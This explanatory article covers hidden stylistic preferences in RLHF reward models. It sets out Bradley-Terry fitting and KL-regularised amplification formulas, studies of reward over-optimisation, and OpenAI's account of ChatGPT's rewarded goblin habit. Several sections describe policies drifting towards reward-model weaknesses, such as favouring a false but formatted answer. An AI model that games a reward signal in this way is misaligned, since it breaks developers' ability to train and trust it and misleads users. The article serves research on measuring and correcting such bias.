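# Finding hidden aesthetic preferences in reward models before optimisation amplifies them

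## What is a hidden aesthetic preference in a reward signal?

A reward signal is the score that determines which answers the training of an AI language model encourages. It has a hidden aesthetic preference when a feature of writing style consistently affects the score in a way the developers neither intended nor know about. The feature may be bold type, length, repeated exclamation marks or frequent use of one kind of metaphor. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, so a small effect on the score can become a habit that users notice. Researchers mostly treat these effects as part of reward model bias, which also includes faults of substance, such as high scores for invented facts.

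### From comparisons to a trained model

The scores are part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Before RLHF starts, a language model has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful for answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. The model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then moves on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers begin to correct this by training the model to imitate good answers.

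Imitation has limits as a training method because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer in each pair a rater preferred.

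The rater may be a paid worker, an ordinary chatbot user, or an AI judge, which is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, so if the winning answer was both more accurate and more heavily formatted, the pair doesn't show which difference the rater cared about. The winner may also be incorrect, since the rater only had to prefer it to the alternative.

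Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. They usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that this number predicts which answers raters would prefer. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, so any taste in the data can still reach the policy.

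### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models tie scores to choices through a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Equal rewards give a preference rate of 50%. A gap of 0.4 gives 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

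Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. Suppose raters saw many pairs that differed only in bold type, and picked the bold version 60 times in 100. The scores that make those choices most probable put the bold version ahead by ln(60/40), again about 0.4, even though nobody decided that bold type should be worth that much. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. A feature that appears more often in winners can therefore get a weight whether or not it caused the win.

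This model's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A score of 3 is good or bad only in comparison with another score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, puts Bradley-Terry scores on the same kind of scale as degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is set by convention. A stylistic preference therefore has to appear as a difference between the scores of two answers.

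*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short, plain and correct. The other was long and cheerful, with bold type scattered through it, and credited the colours to a nonexistent "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. The formula converts that gap of 0.0156 into a prediction that raters would choose the false answer 50.4% of the time, almost an even split.

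How much such a small difference in score matters depends on how developers use the score. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers to one prompt from a model, score them all and keep the highest. This doesn't change the model. Only the order of the scores matters, so if those two answers are the candidates, the one with the autumn hormone is always kept, however small its lead.

Reinforcement learning does change the model, and developers usually limit the change with a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. They subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written therefore needs enough extra reward to offset the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift towards weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The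 penalty depends on the size of the shift and not its direction, so it is the same for a shift towards accuracy as for an equally large shift towards bold type.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes with tests, has terms for what went wrong with the leaves. The quality that a score is meant to measure is called the construct. For a reward model, the construct is typically helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. Developers observe only a rater's click. Differences in scores that come from something other than the construct are called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, when a mathematics exam is written in difficult English, part of the spread in marks reflects reading ability.

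The benchmark RM-Bench gives an idea of how much style affects reward models' choices. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes its design. A language model rewrites each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. The benchmark then pairs every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one. The richer style belongs to the better answer in easy pairs and to the worse answer in hard pairs. Shinoda and colleagues report that the reward model FsfairX picked the better answer in 88% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, which is no better than chance. A far larger model, with 70 billion parameters and the top score on a different benchmark, fell from 93% to 52%. Some of that drop may reflect a real loss of information, since the short versions leave out detail, but the loss would have to be very large to account for all of it.

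Problems like this can go unnoticed because a measurement can be reliable without being valid. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree, whether they come from the same rater a month apart or from different raters on the same day. Validity means that the verdict reflects the construct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" can score very well on a retest while measuring something other than what the developers intended.

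The same is true of taste, and the problem is worse when raters share a preference. If every rater slightly prefers bold type, their agreement rises, and a developer who checks only agreement will conclude that the data is sound. Scores can also form a regular scale while measuring the wrong thing. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark scraped from existing material, whose scores can form a perfectly regular scale of memorisation instead of coding ability. Reliability is still worth checking first, since an inconsistent measurement cannot be valid. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes auditing such data through features of its language, drops any feature that fails a reliability check before considering validity.

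### Three tests

A hidden aesthetic preference has to pass three tests, and the most demanding in practice is that style moves the reward while the content stays the same. A correlation between length and reward is not enough, because longer answers often contain more. The leaf example would not do either: the two answers differ in length, layout, tone and truth all at once. What the test needs is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, average the change in reward over many such pairs and call the result the bias strength:

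bias strength of A = average of [r(answer with A) − r(answer without A)]

Averaging over many prompts also tests for consistency. Reward models are imperfect predictors and will score some answers too high and others too low, but a preference shifts scores in the same direction from one answer to the next. A reward model can favour an attribute for only one type of request, and the preference still counts as consistent within that type.

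The remaining test is that the developers neither intended the effect nor knew of it, which the scores cannot show. A company that wants a bubbly assistant may reward exclamation marks on purpose, and the bias strength would look the same as if the preference were accidental. Length bias is harder to classify. Developers know of it in general because researchers have written about it for years, but they may still not know whether a particular reward model has it or how strongly. The creature metaphors in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* are a clearer case, because the company traced them to a reward signal only after release.

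None of the tests requires the preference to be bad. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, define biases as "consistent and undesirable preferences", and count an attribute only if the reward model favours it while a strong AI judge disfavours it. It helps to ask separately whether a preference is bad, because style is sometimes part of what makes an answer good, and developers who find an unsuspected preference still have to decide whether they want it.

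Whether a formatting preference is merely aesthetic can depend on the request. When Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, on 512 prompts of many kinds, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that it favoured. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A reader following instructions is probably better off with numbered steps, so the extra reward may well track helpfulness. On some topics, the same reward model also favoured triple spaces between words, which don't help any reader.

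Most stylistic features fall between numbered steps, which can help the reader, and triple spaces, which don't. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys and has value of its own, and he objects to the view that RLHF is "just style transfer". He compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests a single practice run, and its warmth is arguably a good part of the help. Some experimental evidence also supports caution about removing stylistic preferences. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate overall, and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

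Deciding which attributes count as aesthetic also takes judgement. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists the biases it targets as length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Formatting and emoji are style, but sycophancy is not, because agreeing with the user changes what the answer claims. Confidence and hedging are partly style and partly content, since "this is" and "this is probably" differ in tone but also make different claims, only one of which may be warranted. Counterfactual pairs are difficult to build for attributes like these because editing the tone also changes the content.

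### Three routes of entry

Human raters are the most obvious source of hidden aesthetic preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, citing earlier work, that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. A reward model trained on those labels can learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

Rubrics and AI judges can also introduce aesthetic preferences. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights, by which a judge scores an answer. Some rubrics reward style openly. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator's request for five mysterious artefacts, and its ten criteria include engaging language and consistency of style and format. Whoever or whatever wrote the rubric intended those preferences, but criteria that never mention style can introduce unintended ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a set of rubrics in which 90.2% of the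 weight lay on criteria that check whether something is present in the answer. Longer answers met those criteria more often, so the rubrics rewarded length without mentioning it. AI judges add their own biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI models has low noise and high bias. An AI judge may be very reliable in the psychometric sense, and that consistency means it can apply the same taste to every label.

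The reward model itself can also contribute. It is built from a language model with its own statistical tendencies, and it has to generalise from a limited number of pairs to answers that no rater saw. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score text higher or lower when a particular language model would have been unusually likely to write it. This likelihood accounted for roughly 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. These are correlations, and text typical of a capable model may simply be better text. But if part of the effect is a preference for familiar phrasing, developers could easily miss it by inspecting the labels alone, and would have to look at how the finished reward model scores answers.

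## How does optimisation turn a slight preference into a habit?

If an attribute adds 0.2 to the reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose the version with it only 55 times in 100. But a model that used the attribute in 1% of its answers before training may use it in a third of them, or nearly all, after training. The outcome depends on the size of the preference, how often the model already used the attribute, and how far the developers let the model change.

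### The amplification formula

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and β is the weight of the penalty on drift. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Write the objective as a sum over all possible answers, require the probabilities to add up to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

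r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ comes from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, and is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy therefore keeps the starting policy's probabilities but reweights each answer by an exponential of its reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect on two answers that were equally likely at the start. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The false answer about the autumn hormone scored only 0.0156 higher than the correct one, but with the same β and equal starting probabilities, it would become about six million times as likely. At β = 0.05, it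 would become only 1.4 times as likely.

A stylistic attribute belongs to many answers at once, so the next step is to add them up. Suppose the reward is q(y), which covers everything else about the answer, plus D if the answer has the attribute. Summing the formula over answers with and without the attribute gives

new odds = old odds × exp(D/β) × (average of exp(q/β) with the attribute) / (average of exp(q/β) without it)

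Both averages are over the starting policy's answers. If the attribute is independent of everything else the reward measures, they are equal and cancel:

new odds = old odds × exp(D/β)

A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. With D = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, which brings the odds to 0.55 and the rate to 0.55/1.55, or about 36%. Other values of β give very different results for the same attribute:

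| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 2,981 | 97% |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so an attribute can go from rare to nearly universal over a narrow range of β. In this example, the attribute appears in half of all answers at β = 0.044.

D is hard to interpret without β and the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Independence is also a strong assumption. Bold type, for example, may appear mostly in longer and better organised answers. If the reward model scores those answers higher for their organisation, optimisation will make bold type more common even when D = 0.

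The formula also describes the end point of perfect optimisation, which real training usually doesn't reach. Without a KL penalty, there is no balance between reward and penalty at which training would settle. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove its source. Under idealised learning with no penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, so the ratio changes exponentially.

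### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling amplifies an attribute too, but with a ceiling. The winning answer can have the attribute only if at least one of the n draws has it. If each draw has it with probability p, all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

rate after best-of-n ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 64, the rate is at most 47%, and it reaches that ceiling only if every answer with the attribute outscores every answer without it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, a model with two equally likely outputs. The better output is selected unless all n draws produce the other, so its rate is 1 − 1/2^n.

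A slight preference usually leaves the rate well below the ceiling, because other differences between the answers determine which one wins most of the time. If those differences give the rewards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an advantage of 0.2 raises the rate from 1% to only about 1.6% with n = 64. Style matters most when the candidates are almost equal in every other respect, because the same 0.2 is then nearly always enough to decide which answer wins, and the rate approaches 47%.

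The difference between 1.6% and 36% reflects how strongly each method optimises. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n moves the model by a KL distance of at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64. In the same example with normally distributed rewards, the best policy at β = 0.05 is at a KL distance of about 200 from the original model.

### Attributes the policy never produces

If the starting policy never produces an attribute, its odds are zero, and multiplying them by exp(D/β) still gives zero. The ceiling for best-of-n is also zero. A reward model may give much higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words, but if the policy never writes them, training has no such answers to reinforce.

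Optimisation can amplify an attribute only if it turns up among the answers that developers sample during training. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but an attribute that occurs once in a million answers has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a training run that samples 100,000.

The base rate therefore matters as much as the reward, and it can change. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, may call for a style in which the attribute is common. Developers may also fine-tune the next model on answers that contain the attribute. A preference that had no effect on one model can then affect its successor.

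### Does the drift penalty keep this in check?

Researchers have studied the wider problem, called over-optimisation, since before chatbots were in common use. It occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without having to pay people for endless comparisons. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold reward as the policies moved away from their starting point. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the results fitted two curves:

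best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold reward that a policy could reach. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

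The same pattern has since appeared elsewhere, including in DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models drifted further. With a weak penalty on drift, quality often peaked after the models had seen only a quarter of the training data. DPO's designers derived it from the same exponential formula, so it has the same trade-off between reward and drift.

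Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability during training. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and, at every model size, when the KL budget was tighter. They suggest that models rely more on simple features when they have little capacity or a tight KL budget. If so, a stronger KL penalty reduces the total change but may make a larger share of it depend on stylistic features such as length.

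*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can also give no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

Collecting more preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable gain in true reward. The limit grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the prediction about data with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gold reward closely followed the predicted curve. Over that range, the number of comparisons grew 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grew by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude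 that developers should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy.

Creative writing is a harder setting because no program can check whether an answer is right. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories, then used their choices to train policies. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a larger gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with judges that answered at once. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained,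 so reasoning may not have caused the worse results, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

All these curves depend on how true quality is measured. In the gold-reward experiments, the gold model both labels the training data and defines true quality, so its preferences count as quality. If it scores bold type more highly, a policy that fills its answers with bold type will appear to improve. These experiments can measure how far a smaller reward model departs from the gold model, but they cannot reveal a preference the two models share.

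### The goblins in ChatGPT

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI described the best-documented case of a rewarded stylistic habit in a commercial product. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff started to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the increases especially alarming.

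The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo reported that some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation". This time, OpenAI's staff found that the habit was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Its system prompt partly explained this, because it asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the parts of the prompt that OpenAI published do not mention creatures.

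Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined.

Matching outputs by task removes some alternative explanations for why creature words went with higher rewards, but the matched outputs were not identical apart from those words. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. The comparison therefore does not show how much reward an answer would lose if only the goblin were replaced with a plain noun.

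The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Developers applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. The amplification formula does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves answers that earn no extra reward unchanged. But one network writes all the answers, so adjusting it for one prompt can change what it writes for others.

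OpenAI also described a feedback loop through the training data. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this made the tic still more likely. In the earlier example, training raised a habit from 1% to 36%. If developers started the next round from a model with that base rate, the same reward and penalty would raise the habit to about 97%. The penalty measures drift only from the latest starting point, so it doesn't count the drift from earlier rounds.

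When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company had already retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy mode.

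For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints. The model was to avoid the listed creatures, and any other animals, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the academic Ethan Mollick commented on the instruction a day before OpenAI published its explanation, guessing that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

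Outsiders could therefore see the habit, but the evidence for its cause comes from OpenAI alone. The company did not publish the size of the reward difference, the penalty weight or how often the model mentioned goblins before training, so nobody else can check the case against the formula. Nor did it report training the same model again without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the Nerdy personality was retired, but this also removed the playful prompt, so the fall could be due to the prompt, the reward or both. There is still a good case that the reward contributed, because the match between rewards and creature words came from training records, and mentions rose in parallel without the prompt, which is hard to explain by the prompt alone.

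### Habits that may have another cause

Without access to training records, it is risky to infer from a habit that a reward must have favoured it, as a study of AI-written stories shows. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, with no other guidance, and collected 20,000 results. At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

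One of the four models belonged to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the words. The words were rare in the text that OLMo 3 first learned from. They were also uncommon in its post-training data, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, or 3.8%, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

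The rising shares don't establish a preference for lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning stories in the preference pairs. If lighthouses were just as common in the losing stories, the labels did not favour them. The share could be higher simply because language models that already had the habit wrote many of the stories.

Hamilton and Mimno offer a different guess, which they leave for future work. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and alignment training may teach a model to avoid such material. If so, lighthouse stories could become common because other stories lose reward, even if no reward model favours lighthouses. This is consistent with the amplification formula, since an answer's share grows whenever the others' rewards fall. The study did not test a reward model, so both explanations remain open.

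The em dash is a similar case. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 models and found 10.6 per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. A sample of published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg argues that models pick up a slight tendency to use em dashes from web text full of dashes and formatting, and that raters who like well-structured prose then amplify it.

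One comparison by Freeburg suggests that later training can reverse a small initial tendency. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words when trained only to predict text, while the version trained to follow instructions produced none. But Meta's instruction training involves more than human preferences, and Freeburg did not test any raters or reward models. The high rates in other models could come from training that rewarded the style, from the examples those models learned to imitate, or from both.

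## How does the taste of human raters get into preference data?

Freeburg's explanation for the em dash assumes that raters prefer a certain kind of prose. Testing an assumption like this requires showing raters the same content in different styles. Educational researchers were already doing this in the 1920s to find out whether neat handwriting earns students better marks.

### A precedent in essay marking

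In most of these experiments, researchers had teachers or trainee teachers mark neat and untidy copies of the same essay. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results and did the same for experiments on spelling, grammar and typing. The effects below are in standard deviations of the marks.

| Difference between the copies | Comparisons | Average effect |
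|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students' essays | 5 | −1.03 |
| Poor handwriting, university students' essays | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

An effect of −1.03 would move an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 15th. Most markers in the handwriting and spelling experiments were supposed to judge content, so these penalties are construct-irrelevant variance (score differences caused by something the marking wasn't meant to measure).

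The penalty for typing is harder to predict, since typed text is easier to read. Graham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which markers expected more polish from typed work and gave handwritten work the benefit of the doubt. In six of the seven typing comparisons, the markers had learned the scoring procedure beforehand, but this training did not remove the penalty.

The handwriting results ranged from −1.30 to +0.07, and only one of the nine comparisons clearly assigned markers at random. *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in l2 writing assessment* found no effect of legibility on the marks four experts gave to essays by second-language students, although these experts too gave typed copies lower marks.

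### Do raters prefer the words that chatbots overuse?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a comparable experiment on chatbot vocabulary. To find suitable words, they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through instruction and preference training. The second version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first.

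Juzek and Ward then generated many versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many overused words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They excluded versions with "delve" and other words already well known as signs of AI writing. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. They asked 400 people to choose between the paired versions, and recruited 90% of them from Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

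Even a preference this slight and easy to miss could matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At β = 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured style almost sevenfold, raising it from 1% of answers to about 6%. The gap is for a whole set of words, so any one of them probably has a smaller effect.

The evidence that the preference exists is weaker than it first appears. The main test treated all 4,039 choices as independent, but each participant contributed up to 20 of them, and they all concerned the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, which gave the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. They report very high significance for this model because they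 compared 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.

The preference also seems to depend on the word. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of choices favoured it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have put participants off. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 201 participants in India tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. ChatGPT wrote those abstracts with instructions to include certain words, which may have made them worse. But the participants may also have learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, raters could come to reject a word they once favoured.

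Neither experiment could establish why raters might favour such words. The raters' age, region or dialect could be responsible, or the rating task itself. Some commentators have suggested that "delve" is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where some raters live. Juzek and Ward looked for the overused words in a collection of texts from many varieties of English and found no support for this idea.

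### Shortcuts

Time pressure is another possible cause. A rushed rater can spot an impressive word faster than a flaw in an argument, and may come to treat the word as a sign of quality. Graham and colleagues recount that in 1929 Sheppard described the same temptation among teachers, some of whom noticed at a glance that a paper was untidy and marked it without reading it.

This is still a conjecture for preference data. Juzek and Ward did not vary how much time participants had. They also excluded people who failed the attention checks or repeatedly answered too fast to have read the text, which probably removed those most likely to take shortcuts. The study lost almost half of the possible ratings to these exclusions and to participants who did not finish.

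Raters may also respond to things outside the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that people may prefer an answer because it arrived sooner. A reward model receives only the finished answers, so it cannot learn a preference for speed itself. It may instead give extra reward to whatever style the faster chatbot uses.

The order in which answers are presented also affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters gave higher ratings to the answer that came second, whether they read the answers or listened to them. Developers can randomise the order so that this bias averages out over many pairs. They can't randomise style in the same way, because it is part of the answer.

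### A liking for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text as truer when it is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this gives raters a preference for conventional text, which they call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. They then write the reward as

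r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how strongly the answers' probabilities under a base model predicted which was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Part of α could reflect real quality, such as clearer prose, because equally correct answers are not always equally useful.

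Putting this reward into the amplification formula gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues computed them from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

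Typicality bias could help explain why chatbots repeat the same joke, and why *One Bias After Another* found a link between likelihood and reward, but it poorly explains habits that were rare to begin with. The base version of Llama hardly ever wrote "nuanced", so a preference for probable text should have made the word even rarer, and the same presumably applies to mentions of goblins.

A loss of variety isn't inevitable either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that a model's answers can be less or more varied than the human answers it should match, depending on the model and dataset. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide no evidence about whether raters have the bias.

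### The state of the rater

A rater's judgments may also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, first appeared July 2026) suggests that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall preference rate rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

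Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not remove this shift, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

This arithmetic is sound under its assumptions, but the values of f, δ and the correlation are only illustrations. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions but have not yet tested any. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it would require records that only companies hold.

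One of the predictions about the finished models is that the validating style will be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions. A planned pilot would look for this pattern in three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. It could show whether the proposed measures of the style are reliable, but not whether the raters' state caused the style.

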